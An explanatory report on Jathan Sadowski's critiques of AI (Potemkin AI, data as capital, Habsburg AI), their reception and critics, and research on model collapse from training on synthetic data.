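# Jathan Sadowski's political economy of AI: its influence and its critics

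## What Sadowski argues: Potemkin AI, data as capital and Habsburg AI

Jathan Sadowski is a social scientist who studies the political economy of technology, or how ownership, labour, profit and power shape a society and the machines it builds. He is a senior lecturer at Monash University in Melbourne, where he currently researches insurance and climate risk. He also co-hosts *This Machine Kills*, a weekly podcast on technology. His two books are *Too Smart* (2020) and *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025).

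Sadowski is known as a critic of artificial intelligence largely for three ideas. In 2018 he used the term Potemkin AI for systems that companies or governments present as automated while hidden people do much of the work. In 2019 he argued that firms treat data as capital, accumulating it as they do money, as an end in itself and not only to sell. In 2023 he added Habsburg AI, a model trained so heavily on other models' output that it becomes distorted, as if inbred.

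In each case Sadowski asks who owns the system, who works for it and who profits. Safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI under control, are concerned with existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the disagreement between them and critics like Sadowski is over which claims about AI are hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and benefit those who sell the technology.

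### Potemkin AI

Sadowski introduced the term "Potemkin AI" in a 2018 essay of the same name in *Real Life* magazine. The name comes from the Russian minister who built fake villages to impress Catherine II. The essay begins with the Mechanical Turk, a hoax that Sadowski thinks many AI products repeat. The Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled it in 1770 as a life-size wooden figure, seated at a cabinet, that appeared to play chess by itself. Before each exhibition he opened the cabinet to show the audience gears and levers. A chess master hid behind the fake machinery while the doors were open, then played the game from inside with magnets.

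Sadowski's examples include SpinVox, a voicemail-to-text company accused of using human transcribers, and M, a Facebook personal assistant that relied on people until the company shut it down in 2018. He also mentions app developers who had humans read private emails to run services such as price comparison. Sadowski insists that the problem goes beyond a few bad actors in a healthy industry. His examples show the practice in quite different products, but he gives no count, so they don't establish how common it was.

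Sadowski distinguishes Potemkin AI from the more familiar complaint that algorithms are black boxes. Engineers call a device a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. An algorithm can become one because only a few specialists understand the description of it, or because its owner protects it as a trade secret, as Coca-Cola does its recipe. The owner of a Potemkin system also gives the public a false account of how it works. Kempelen opened the cabinet and explained the machine, but his explanation was a lie. This difference matters in practice because a court could force a company to publish its code and still learn nothing about an office full of low-paid staff doing what the code supposedly does.

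Why bother with the façade? Sadowski's answer is profit and power, and he works through one case of each.

His example of the profit motive is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website named after Kempelen's machine. Employers post small routine jobs there, such as tagging pictures or filling in surveys, and hundreds of thousands of scattered workers do them. One study that Sadowski cites put the median wage at around $2 an hour. Many of the employers hope that software will eventually do these tasks, and the cheap labour lets them operate until it can. Hiding that labour also protects their funding, since investors who learn that a product runs on people may doubt that the technology will ever arrive.

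Amazon is open about the workers, so the site is an awkward example of deception, as Sadowski acknowledges. He defends the example by drawing on Lilly Irani, a scholar of digital labour, who argues that the interface lets programmers call on people as if they were software. Employers know the workers exist but can still treat them as a machine. This is a real complaint but a weaker one than an accusation of fraud, and it stretches the term to cover designs that merely help people forget what they already know.

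Sadowski's example of Potemkin AI as a tool of power is Chinese police surveillance. Cameras at a busy intersection could by then catch jaywalkers, display their details on a public screen and text them a fine. Sadowski doubts that the system was as automatic as it looked. He cites a *New York Times* report that teams of people were still sorting photographs and data by hand for police systems that officials hoped to run on AI later. Meanwhile, the authorities were campaigning to persuade the public that the high-tech security state had already arrived. Human analysts get tired and make mistakes, but people who believe that a tireless machine is watching every camera will obey whether or not the software works.

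Near the end of the Real Life essay, Sadowski qualifies his argument, writing that the problem is not necessarily "that AI doesn't work" but the hype and the aims of those who pay for development. He names a colleague, Kazjon Grace, as one of plenty of researchers who advance the science without overpromising. The essay's judgements about capability, such as that even dull online piecework was too hard for machines, apply to 2018. Its charge of concealment doesn't depend on the date, because a firm that hides its workers has misled its customers however good its software later becomes. Sadowski also worries that the pretence gets people used to the idea that machines should make decisions about them before any machine is able to.

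### Data as capital

AI companies depend on data as well as hidden workers. In *When data is capital*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Big Data & Society*, Sadowski argues that data is better understood as capital. Most writers on the subject, he observes, assume that it is a commodity, something that firms produce and sell. He takes the distinction between capital and commodities from Karl Marx.

Marx described two circuits of money (M) and commodities (C). In the first, C-M-C, a worker sells labour power for a wage and spends the wage on coffee. The circuit ends there because the worker's aim was to have the coffee. In the second, M-C-M′, an investor buys a commodity in order to sell it for more money, and the difference, M′ − M, is surplus value. This circuit has no natural end, because the investor can put M′ back in to yield M″, and so on. Money counts as capital only while it moves in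 this way, so proceeds that the investor spends on dinner are no longer capital.

There were already two common ways of fitting data into this scheme. One treats it as a raw material, "the new oil", which firms use up in making other things. The other treats it as a product that platforms sell to advertisers, made by the unpaid work of people who post, click and exercise wearing fitness trackers. Sadowski contends that firms do not stop collecting data, though on either view a sensible firm would eventually have reason to, once it had enough raw material or could find no more buyers.

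To explain why, he draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that money is only one form of capital. A university degree or an art collection is cultural capital, and a network of well-placed acquaintances is social capital. Each is distinct from money, but its holder can convert it into money under certain conditions. Sadowski treats data as another form of capital. It derives from economic capital and can be converted back into it, but a firm may also value data for the power it gives over people and things, and may accumulate it with no immediate prospect of converting it.

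Sadowski's evidence is mostly about how firms talk and behave. Companies used to delete data because storage cost money, but now they keep everything they can and work out the use later. A strategist at the software company Oracle said that data meets the textbook definition of capital. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had held senior posts at Google and Baidu, told an audience in 2017 that large companies sometimes launch products for the data rather than the revenue. Ng's remark is good evidence that firms will give up income to get data, but weaker evidence that they want data as an end in itself, since he went on to say that they make money from it through a different product. The thesis is better supported by the data firms collect with no product in mind, though Sadowski adds that the conditions for turning that data into money may never arrive.

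He announces five ways in which firms and governments get value from data, and then lists six:

- They profile and target people. Credit bureaus score borrowers, and shops can charge different customers different prices.
- They optimise systems. Amazon has patented a wristband that tracks where warehouse workers' hands are and buzzes when they work inefficiently.
- They manage and control things, from a person's diet to a city's traffic.
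- They model probabilities. HunchLab, a tool that forecasts crime for police departments, takes in the locations of bars and churches, and even phases of the moon.
- They build things. Uber could not run without live data on drivers and passengers, and AI systems need mountains of varied data.
- They protect the value of assets. Sensors in a building or a vehicle can help its owner slow the usual loss of value through wear.

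A refrigerator shows how the logic works. An ordinary one keeps food cold, and the manufacturer earns money when it sells the appliance. A smart refrigerator also records which brands the household likes, what people eat and when, and which food is about to go off. After the sale, the company can use that record to send advertisements, recommend sponsored recipes, or order more milk. Police might use the connection to look into the house. Because the appliance has become a means of producing data, it may make sense to sell it very cheaply to get it into more kitchens.

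Sadowski thinks this was already happening in 2017, when the American manufacturer Whirlpool asked the US government for tariffs against its Korean rivals LG and Samsung. Drawing on an article in *The New Yorker*, he attributes the Korean firms' low prices to the data they expected to collect from customers. This reading of their strategy is plausible, but he gives no figures for what the data earned them.

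He deliberately calls all this "extraction", by which he means taking data from people without meaningful consent and fair compensation. People make data by recording things, but the term "data mining" suggests that it already exists in the world like ore, free for whoever digs it up.

Sadowski regards clicking "agree" as acquiescence rather than consent, and he thinks the case is fairly simple. Users cannot negotiate the standard contract, and they lose the service if they refuse it. He cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters in a year would take 76 days at eight hours a day. He compares taking data on these terms to theft.

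Compensation is harder, he admits, because one person's data may be worth almost nothing, while the pooled data of millions can be immensely valuable. He suggests asking what, if anything, the company offers in return, and how large the gap is between that and what the company gains. Facebook and Google at least provide a service, which some users may think a fair trade. Data brokers, which compile and sell dossiers on individuals, often give nothing to people who have never heard of them, in an industry with estimated revenues of $200 billion a year. The brokers fail on the first question alone. The second is harder to apply, because almost any profitable business gains more than it pays out, and Sadowski does not say how large the gap must be to be unfair.

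If data is capital, Sadowski argues, governments can impose something like capital controls, with rules on which data companies may collect and how, where they may send and store it, and how much any one company may hold. He also raises the possibility of running crucial parts of the data economy as public infrastructure, a proposal he found in *The Economist*. He thinks firms that accumulate data are continuing the finance capitalism of recent decades, with many of the same habits, rather than starting a new economic era.

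Sadowski also makes this argument in his first book, *Too Smart*. According to Monash University's *Book release*, he argues that smart technology is driven by two imperatives, to extract data from everybody and to expand control over them, and he traces both through the self, the home and the city.

### Habsburg AI

A company that wants ever more data can use synthetic data, which is training data produced by generative models (models that produce text and images) instead of people. Making Science Public's *‘Habsburg AI’* reproduces a February 2023 tweet in which Sadowski described where he thought this would lead. He wrote that he had coined the term "Habsburg AI" on his podcast for a system that has learned so much from what other generative models produce that it turns into an "inbred mutant", probably with grotesque features. The Habsburgs were a European dynasty whose Spanish branch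 married cousins to cousins and uncles to nieces for generations. The family became famous for its jaws, and the Spanish branch died out in 1700.

In the same tweet he placed the new term in "the lineage of Potemkin AI". He did not explain the connection, but both terms concern systems that need people more than their owners would like. Potemkin AI relies on hidden human workers, while Habsburg AI gets worse because its makers have tried to do without people as a source of data.

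Habsburg AI began as a joking prediction in a tweet. In *Poisoning the AI well* (2026), Heuer describes Sadowski's fears at the time as largely theoretical. Researchers have since measured a loss of quality and variety when they train successive generations of models on model output, and they call this model collapse. Sadowski gave Heuer a more careful definition than the one in the tweet, saying that inbred systems have "a higher chance" of exaggerated features and unexpected mutations because synthetic data lacks the diversity of what people produce. He said nobody yet knows how much synthetic data a model can tolerate before it collapses. He allowed that companies might have made advances they were keeping secret, and added that they have every reason to play down the problem to investors.

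### How the 2025 book joins the three

University of California Press lists eight chapters in *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, two introductory and the others on innovation, data, labour, landlords, risk and futures. In the title, the mechanic stands for knowing how a machine works, and the Luddite for knowing why somebody built it, whose purposes it serves and when people should take it apart.

A fantasy that Sadowski attributes to investors ties the three ideas together. He described it to Hendrix (2025), in *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, as a "perpetual value machine" that would create and capture unlimited surplus value without labour. Workers want wages and time off, and they complain, so a machine that did everything they do would free capital from them. He thinks this hope, far more than consumer demand, explains the enormous sums going into AI.

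The chapter on labour, which covers Potemkin AI, argues that a machine that can do without human labour does not exist. In a *Red Pepper* review that shares the book's title, *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Lacey picks out the content moderators, "ghost drivers" and humans behind chatbots whose work the products conceal. Kevin Crane, reviewing the book for the socialist website Counterfire, recounts a case in which a company employs people to train a chatbot to imitate them, but the chatbot goes wrong and the staff end up having to imitate it. He also sets out the theoretical reason why the fantasy of replacing labour must fail, which is that capital is accumulated surplus labour, so if labour became worthless, capital would too. That step needs Marx's theory of value. A reader who rejects the theory can still accept that today's systems rely on hidden workers, but has no reason to think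 that they always will.

Data is the other ingredient, and Sadowski repeats his 2019 thesis that firms pursue it even when they can foresee no use for it. Forelle (2026) reports that he also says the people who build models enjoy the prestige, while those who clean and prepare the data go largely unrecognised. Crane places Habsburg AI in this part of the argument. Firms want more data than people have made, so they train their models on the output of models.

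Sadowski argues that people keep paying for machines that do not yet work as promised because the companies are selling a future. He told Hendrix that sociologists call this the business of expectations. A firm presents a technology as inevitable, or already here, so that people start to act as if it were. This gives the technology time to become normal and perhaps to start working. He had made much the same point in 2018 about cheap labour on Amazon's site and about the Chinese police. Forelle notes that in the book Sadowski describes companies as treating the future itself as "a colonial frontier".

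If expectations have this much influence, refusing them is a form of resistance, and Sadowski's practical advice starts there. The original Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, chose which machines to smash. If two owners had the same loom in the same factory, the Luddites would break the one belonging to the owner who was notorious for underpaying workers or making the job more dangerous. Most of Sadowski's modern examples are less violent. An office worker can decline to use an AI tool and explain to the boss why it makes the work worse. He also counts the US Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan as Luddite, because it made companies delete algorithms they had built on illicitly acquired data.

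According to Crane's account of the book, Sadowski also warns that his fellow critics of technology too often fall into "criti-hype", accepting everything the industry promises about its products and adding only that the results will be bad.

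## How the terms spread, and what scholars of capitalism object to

Sadowski's three terms have spread in different ways. Journalists took up Habsburg AI, academics cite data as capital, and Potemkin AI is one of several names for much the same thing. Scholars who share his concern with capitalism have argued mostly about data, and they usually criticize a group of related theories rather than Sadowski himself.

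### Habsburg AI

When Sadowski announced the term in 2023, he said that it needed its own essay, but it spread without one. Blogs repeated the one-line definition, and in 2024 Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, used the term and credited Sadowski. Sadowski had predicted grotesque features, but in the passage that Making Science Public quotes, Zitron predicts a model that grows "increasingly more generic and empty" until it produces bland business-speak.

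The term reached a much larger audience that summer. In late July 2024 *Nature* published a paper on model collapse, and a week later researchers at Rice and Stanford published another, naming the problem Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. In early August the news agency AFP reported on both papers in a story that opened with Sadowski's phrase. The story, *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?*, ran in The Guardian Nigeria and Malaysia's The Star, among others. Sadowski told AFP that his term had "aged very well". Other experts told the agency that the problem was overstated or fixable.

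Martin Disley, a doctoral researcher at the University of Edinburgh, illustrated the metaphor with a series of portraits. According to CVF Art's *Habsburg AI Portrait Studies*, Disley repeatedly retrained an open-source imitation of the image generator Midjourney on its own output, then used it to generate portraits of men and women. The retraining narrowed the model's range towards the average, and the faces came out as exaggerated versions of its usual style. The grotesque output Sadowski describes and the generic output Zitron describes may therefore be the same defect, since a model that has lost its variety can only repeat its usual style. Disley picked the final images from hundreds and retouched them, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure it.

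Since then the phrase has become less closely tied to Sadowski. Wikipedia gives it as another name for model collapse. In June 2026 the head of a Polish AI company told the newspaper Rzeczpospolita that people in the industry say "AI Habsburgów", and did not mention Sadowski. The article, *AI staje się coraz głupsza?* (2026), blames the decline of online content on the laziness of people who let machines do their thinking. It uses Sadowski's image but leaves out his political economy, which explained the problem by companies wanting more data than people have produced.

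### Data as capital

The 2019 paper spread through academic citations. Exaly, a website that ranks journal articles by citations, places it seventh in *Big Data & Society*, with 396. The six papers above it are all older. The newest papers on the list date from 2021, so the count is probably some years old and the current figure higher. Monash University also lists a 2022 prize from the journal for its most cited article, presumably this one.

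Some of the paper's readers are in Latin America. A research site at Mexico's national university published a Spanish summary in 2020. In Argentina, Becerra, Mezzadra and Gambino (2025), in *Mapeando la datificación*, surveyed 904 articles on datafication, the conversion of social life into data. They cite Sadowski among the writers who see it as an imperative to turn everything possible into data, and they translate a long passage in which he compares data collection to land grabs and mining. They add that writers like these see the problem as political, a matter of domination, rather than economic. Since the paper is about what economic form data takes, this suggests that at least some of those citations are for the charge of extraction and not for the thesis in the title.

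### Potemkin AI and its rivals

Other writers also noticed the people behind the machines. In the same year, 2018, the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor published an essay that introduced the word "fauxtomation". In 2019 the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri followed with the book *Ghost Work*.

The three terms overlap but are not interchangeable. Taylor argues in *The Automation Charade* that because people are not curious about how a service works, they give automation too much credit and fail to value the labour of others. Her term, fauxtomation, also covers work that a company passes to its customers. Orange Pill Wiki's *Fauxtomation* gives the example of self-checkout, where shoppers do the cashier's job unpaid. This is not Potemkin AI, because nobody pretends that software is scanning the groceries. Potemkin AI also differs from ghost work in that it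 describes the owner's pretence rather than the workers' situation.

Writers choose freely among these and other terms. When Amazon cut back its checkout-free shopping system, which had relied on hidden workers, Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* called the system "fauxtomation". Meer's *Ghost work behind the curtain* called it "Potemkin AI". Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, write of "ghost workers" and of "heteromation", meaning automation that depends on human labour. A researcher writing in Tech Policy Press' *Don't Be Fooled* prefers "pre-automation", a term coined with colleagues at Princeton. It describes how companies attract investment and move towards a monopoly before their software exists, by employing people to do what the software is supposed to do.

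A few examples are not enough to rank the terms, but they give no reason to think that Potemkin AI is the leading one. Writers on hidden labour today could have got the idea from Taylor, from Gray and Suri, or from older work, so it is hard to say how much of the discussion is due to Sadowski. His term adds an accusation of deceit, which makes it more pointed than the others but applicable to fewer cases.

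### Is data capital?

The argument over data is partly about what investors think they are buying when they buy shares in a technology company. In *Data as asset?*, Birch, Cochrane and Ward (2021) studied how Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook, and outsiders such as investors, account for, govern and value personal data. They found that the firms turn their users and "user engagement" into assets, things a firm controls and expects to earn from. The firms do this by measuring both and presenting the numbers as future revenue, rather than by extending their ownership of the data as such. Birch and colleagues call this technique "techcraft". Their finding departs from the usual view that the five firms are dominant because they control personal data, which has become a new class of asset.

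They criticize a common view rather than Sadowski in particular, but their finding bears on him. Much of his evidence is what companies say, like the Oracle strategist who described data as capital, or a 2014 video in which the manufacturer Siemens urged people to understand data as an asset. How firms and investors value a business is better evidence on this point than how firms advertise. But Sadowski wrote in 2019 that the capitalist cares less about any one collection of data than about "the unceasing flow of data-creating", and a count of engaged users is a reasonable measure of that flow. His examples also include insurers, manufacturers and city governments, which a study of five American giants leaves out. Still, if investors value companies for their audiences, data looks more like a means of keeping and selling those audiences than an end in itself.

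Economists outside the Marxist tradition find this less puzzling. In *The Missing Value of Data*, Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) treat data as an asset. They estimate how much data firms hold from how well the firms forecast their own revenue, then adjust for depreciation. They also count data as a means of payment, because people exchange it for services and national accounts miss the exchange. Their total is about 1.5% of GDP, which is a large sum but hardly supports the Oracle strategist's claim that data is "on par with financial capital".

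Some Marxists make a more basic objection, that raw data has no value at all. Bolaño and Zanghelini (2025), in *Data Economy*, base this on a distinction in Marx. A thing that people merely detach from its surroundings, such as a fish they catch, is an object provided by nature. It becomes a raw material with value only when labour transforms it. They argue that recording and storing people's clicks is only detachment, and that value comes later, when workers turn the stored data into something usable, such as information to guide property developers.

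Bolaño and Zanghelini suggest that stored data may be a new sort of fictitious capital, which would explain why anyone pays for it. Fictitious capital is Marx's name for a claim on income that does not exist yet, and a share is the standard example. A company with a huge store of data can sell the promise of what the data will earn, and speculators can trade on that promise, although the data itself is worth nothing so far.

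Bolaño and Zanghelini criticise "fetishistic views that attribute intrinsic value to things", though their summary of the article does not name Sadowski. They also reject the idea that the data economy has broken with an age led by finance. This does not count against Sadowski, who denied in 2019 that he was announcing a new epoch. But they disagree outright with him about where data comes from. Sadowski rejects the term "data mining" and prefers "data manufacturing". If he is right, labour has gone into the data from the start, and the comparison of data to fish is a poor one.

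Sadowski's main defence draws on Bourdieu, who counts a university degree as capital even though it yields no surplus value. If data is capital in this sense, it need not have value in Marx's sense. The defence works, but it creates a problem, because Sadowski still relies on Marx to explain why firms never stop collecting data. Marx's explanation is about money, which a capitalist invests in order to have more of it, and people don't accumulate degrees that way. Sadowski also argues that a data bank gains uses as it grows larger and more diverse, so its value rises faster than its size. But a firm that collects for that reason wants data for its uses, not simply to have more of it.

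Fictitious capital explains more easily why firms hoard data. A firm will keep data it cannot use as long as investors believe the data will make money one day, and Sadowski himself says it may never do so. Bolaño and Zanghelini offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. To support it, a study would have to show that a store of unused data raises what investors will pay for a company, independently of its users and sales.

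Another objection is that the language of extraction obscures workers. Saha raises it in *Theorising Digital Dispossession* against Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who liken data collection to the colonial seizure of land. Saha argues that this way of thinking focuses on what is taken and neglects the people whose labour gave it value. Saha would rather study the recommendation algorithm, which learns from what users watch and click. In Saha's account, users' unpaid activity accumulates in the algorithm, which then acts as capital and absorbs more activity.

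Food delivery is one of Saha's main cases. Between mid-2021 and late 2023, the American company DoorDash took only about 12% of the value of its orders as revenue, and it lost money once research and administration were included. When Saha wrote, its shares were worth 65% less than when it went public. Saha thinks investors had paid for captive users and the hope of monopoly profits. This is close to what Birch and colleagues found in much larger firms, and it is the kind of speculation Bolaño and Zanghelini have in mind. In all three accounts, expected income matters more than the data a company holds.

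Saha does not cite Sadowski, but the objection partly applies to him. Sadowski also speaks of extraction, and in 2019 he described the subsidised internet services that Facebook and Google offered in India and Africa as imperialist tactics updated for the digital age. He drew on a paper that Saha groups with the theory of data colonialism. Saha reports that several scholars warn against such comparisons, including Christian Fuchs, who points out that colonialism involved physical violence and extermination, which data collection does not.

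Sadowski does write about labour, however. Potemkin AI is entirely about hidden work, and in the 2019 paper he says that companies make billions from the "digital labour" of users while paying them little or nothing. But he never settles what makes this wrong. He calls it theft, which implies that people own their data, and he also calls it exploitation, by which he means an unfair offer for work or goods. In Marx's theory, by contrast, an employer exploits workers even when the wage is fair by market standards.

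The legal theorist Salomé Viljoen does discuss Sadowski by name, and she treats him as an ally. Her *Data as Property?* (2020), in the magazine *Phenomenal World*, lists him with Shoshana Zuboff and Julie Cohen among the theorists of "informational capitalism". The show notes for *Why We Need a Democratic Approach to Data*, her interview on the technology podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, put Sadowski and Cohen on the side she prefers and Zuboff and Couldry on the other.

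Viljoen criticizes reformers who want companies to pay people for their data, and those who want every person to have the right to refuse collection. She argues that data about one person is useful or harmful because it supports inferences about others. US immigration authorities, for example, bought access to location data from millions of phones, gathered through weather and game apps, and used it to track and arrest people. Paying the phones' owners would not have helped the people arrested, and would have made the trade look more legitimate. A right to refuse could hinder public healthcare or housing, which may need data from everyone.

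This is awkward for Sadowski, whose two tests of extraction are consent and compensation. A company could pass both and still do the harm Viljoen describes. Her remedy is democratic control, modeled on the census or Barcelona's civic data trust, which gives citizens more say over what the city collects and why. This resembles the public infrastructure Sadowski suggested. She also thinks what data is may matter less than who governs it, and she doubts that the law of capital is well suited to governing it, since she considers financial regulation "deeply anti-democratic". Sadowski's other proposal, for something like capital controls, is modeled on financial regulation.

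### Reviews of *The Mechanic and the Luddite*

The 2025 book has had a friendly reception, much of it from people who already share its politics. The Left Book Club chose it for April 2026. In the Slovenian journal *Teorija in praksa*, Enej Zorman (2025) praised the terms Potemkin AI and Habsburg AI as witty tools that help researchers and draw in the general public. Zorman found that the book sometimes stays on the surface, but attributed this to its breadth and noted that Sadowski admits it.

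Lacey is more critical of the ending. She thinks Sadowski's analysis is so strong that the last chapter, which opens by admitting that it has no solutions, may leave readers unsure what to do. He calls for active intervention but alludes only vaguely to smashing things. She fears "an individualised and abstract politics of refusal" that lacks the necessary scale or force. His example of an office worker who declines to use an AI tool seems to support her concern, because one employee arguing with a manager lacks the organisation of the original Luddite campaign. Lacey notes that the chapter on landlords ends with data centres, a physical side of the industry that she is sure would inspire a militant Luddite.

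Forelle, a scholar at the University of Virginia, recommends the book for teaching but also makes the most searching criticisms of it. One is that Sadowski writes in broad generalisations. He recognises that digital technologies cross borders, but he rarely examines what they become in a particular place. Saha's article illustrates what local detail can add. Delivery apps in India entered a market where Mumbai's lunch carriers already ran an efficient network on public transport, so it is hard to credit the apps with inventing the service.

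Forelle is also disappointed that Sadowski follows Marxist theory so closely without reflecting on its weaknesses. This matters because his strongest claims, about labour and data, depend on that theory, and even a clear introduction to Marx doesn't give readers who doubt the theory a reason to accept it.

The last of these criticisms is that the book leaves some people in the background. Forelle says that Sadowski seems to acknowledge that white men largely built the economies he describes, but makes too little use of feminist, decolonial and disability scholarship that could have exposed the sexism, racism, imperialism and ableism supporting them. Sadowski had seen part of this gap himself in 2019, when he wrote that government agencies and financial institutions systematically track poor people of colour, and that facial recognition misidentifies people of colour when developers train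 it mostly on white male faces. He also called for further work on this unevenness and listed recent books on race, gender and technology for others to build on, but by Forelle's account he still had not made much use of them six years later.

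## Does the approach underrate what AI can do?

The name "Potemkin AI" suggests that there is nothing behind the front, and "Habsburg AI" suggests a bloodline about to die out. A reader who learns only the names could reasonably expect the technology to disappoint, yet it has kept improving since Sadowski coined them. People who expect AI to fail also have little reason to regulate it, or to bargain with an employer over it before it arrives.

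Critics mostly aim this objection at the left in general. Dan Kagan-Kans gives a full version in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in February 2026. His targets include the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna, who call AI a con, and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls it a "spicy autocomplete machine". Sadowski is not among them. Kagan-Kans argues that these writers treat the debatable claim that language models only predict the next word as proof that the models cannot do much. Climate sceptics used to argue in the same way from the fact that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which doesn't show how much heat it traps.

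The most damaging example is a forecast in the magazine *n+1*, which wrote in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement was already slowing and would stall. Within weeks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had released the three models that, in Kagan-Kans's view, made AI capable of changing daily life.

Kagan-Kans also finds it odd that the same critics expect bosses to replace workers with AI and insist that AI can't do the work. These claims conflict less than they seem to, since a manager can sack people and rely on a product that works badly. The article also doesn't establish what readers have come to believe, because its evidence is quotations from magazines and social media. Other progressives are divided over the charge. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, accepts that the left could lose the political battle over AI, while one rebuttal is titled *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*.

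The charge of underrating AI is harder to make against Sadowski than against Doctorow, because Sadowski wrote in a 2018 Real Life essay that the problem was not necessarily that AI doesn't work. But in the same essay he described many applications as "more like simulations of AI". Whether his terms mislead depends on how well each fits the evidence.

### Hidden workers

Sadowski's term "Potemkin AI" covers both workers who secretly produce a system's output while the customer waits and workers who help to train a model. A company may hide and underpay either group, but the capability is fake only in the first case, where the system would fail if the workers stopped. If the accusations against the voicemail company SpinVox were right, messages would have gone untranscribed without its workers. A trained model keeps working when the people who tag pictures or rate a chatbot's answers stop for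 the day.

The shopping app Nate is a clear case, if the prosecutors are right. It offered to complete a purchase on any website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million and told investors that AI made the purchases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. According to the indictment, the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand.

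The meeting assistant Fireflies started in much the same way, according to co-founder Sam Udotong. In a 2025 LinkedIn post, he recalled charging $100 a month for an AI that would join customers' calls, when he and his partner were actually dialling in, sitting silently and taking the notes themselves. He said they did this for more than a hundred meetings before automating the job.

Builder.ai is a more famous but less certain case. The London company sold app development with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. When it became insolvent in May 2025, a story spread worldwide that Natasha had really been 700 engineers in India. Former employees told the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* that this was false. The company did use human developers to build its customers' apps, and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2019 that it exaggerated its AI, but neither fact means that people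 were posing as a chatbot. The story probably spread so easily because readers had learned to expect hidden human workers behind AI.

No such arrangement could explain what language models do in general. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and run it at home. The model will still respond with the internet switched off, when no contractor could be typing its answers.

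Recent models are also getting better at skills that matter for AI research and development, the work that produces new models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on tests of public models at METR, an independent evaluator.

The term "Potemkin AI" therefore fits particular companies much better than it fits the field. Sadowski's accusation against a firm like Nate still holds, as does his observation that companies use cheap labour until their software works. Fireflies did this, but it eventually built the working software, an outcome that the name "Potemkin" excludes.

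### Model collapse

Habsburg AI is easier to test, because researchers can train models on the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the *Nature* paper behind much of the press coverage, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trace the damage to three kinds of error, mainly sampling error. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a new model learns from 500 sentences written by its predecessor. Even if the predecessor reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 mentions the disease. In that case, the new model learns nothing about the disease and cannot pass the information to its successor.

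The other two errors come from the models, which may be too simple to represent the data or may learn it imperfectly. Each generation of models adds its own errors to those it inherits. Rare material disappears first, in early collapse. By late collapse, the output looks little like the original data and often has much less variety.

To see this in a language model, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for nine generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled paragraph about church architecture. The ninth-generation model, which fits Sadowski's image of an "inbred mutant", listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

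But the output about jackrabbits came from a series of models trained on no real data after the first round. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) took this further by adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose from one generation to the next when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell at every size they tried when they added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Preventing drift therefore seems to require keeping a fixed original dataset, whether people or a model wrote it.

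The team also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. Call the number of inputs d, the number of data points added in each generation T, and the variance of the random noise σ². The error of the nth model, beyond the noise that nobody could predict, is:

- Replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n
- Accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

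With 10 inputs, 111 data points and a noise variance of 1, the part that the formulas share is 10/100, or 0.1, which is the first model's error in both cases. By the tenth generation, the error is 1.0 under replacement but only about 0.155 under accumulation. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so under accumulation the error stays below 0.165 however long the process runs. It stays bounded because the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

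Accumulation also gives each model more data. To check whether this explains the whole advantage, Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a third method, in which the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The table shows each method's error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replacement | Growing but all synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
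| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More data slows the damage, but without the original data the error has no ceiling.

Models can still get worse when there is a ceiling on error. The tenth model in the accumulation column is 55% worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also warns that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even under accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer had glasses or accessories.

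Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two teams disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other said it was not collapse because the error had stopped rising.

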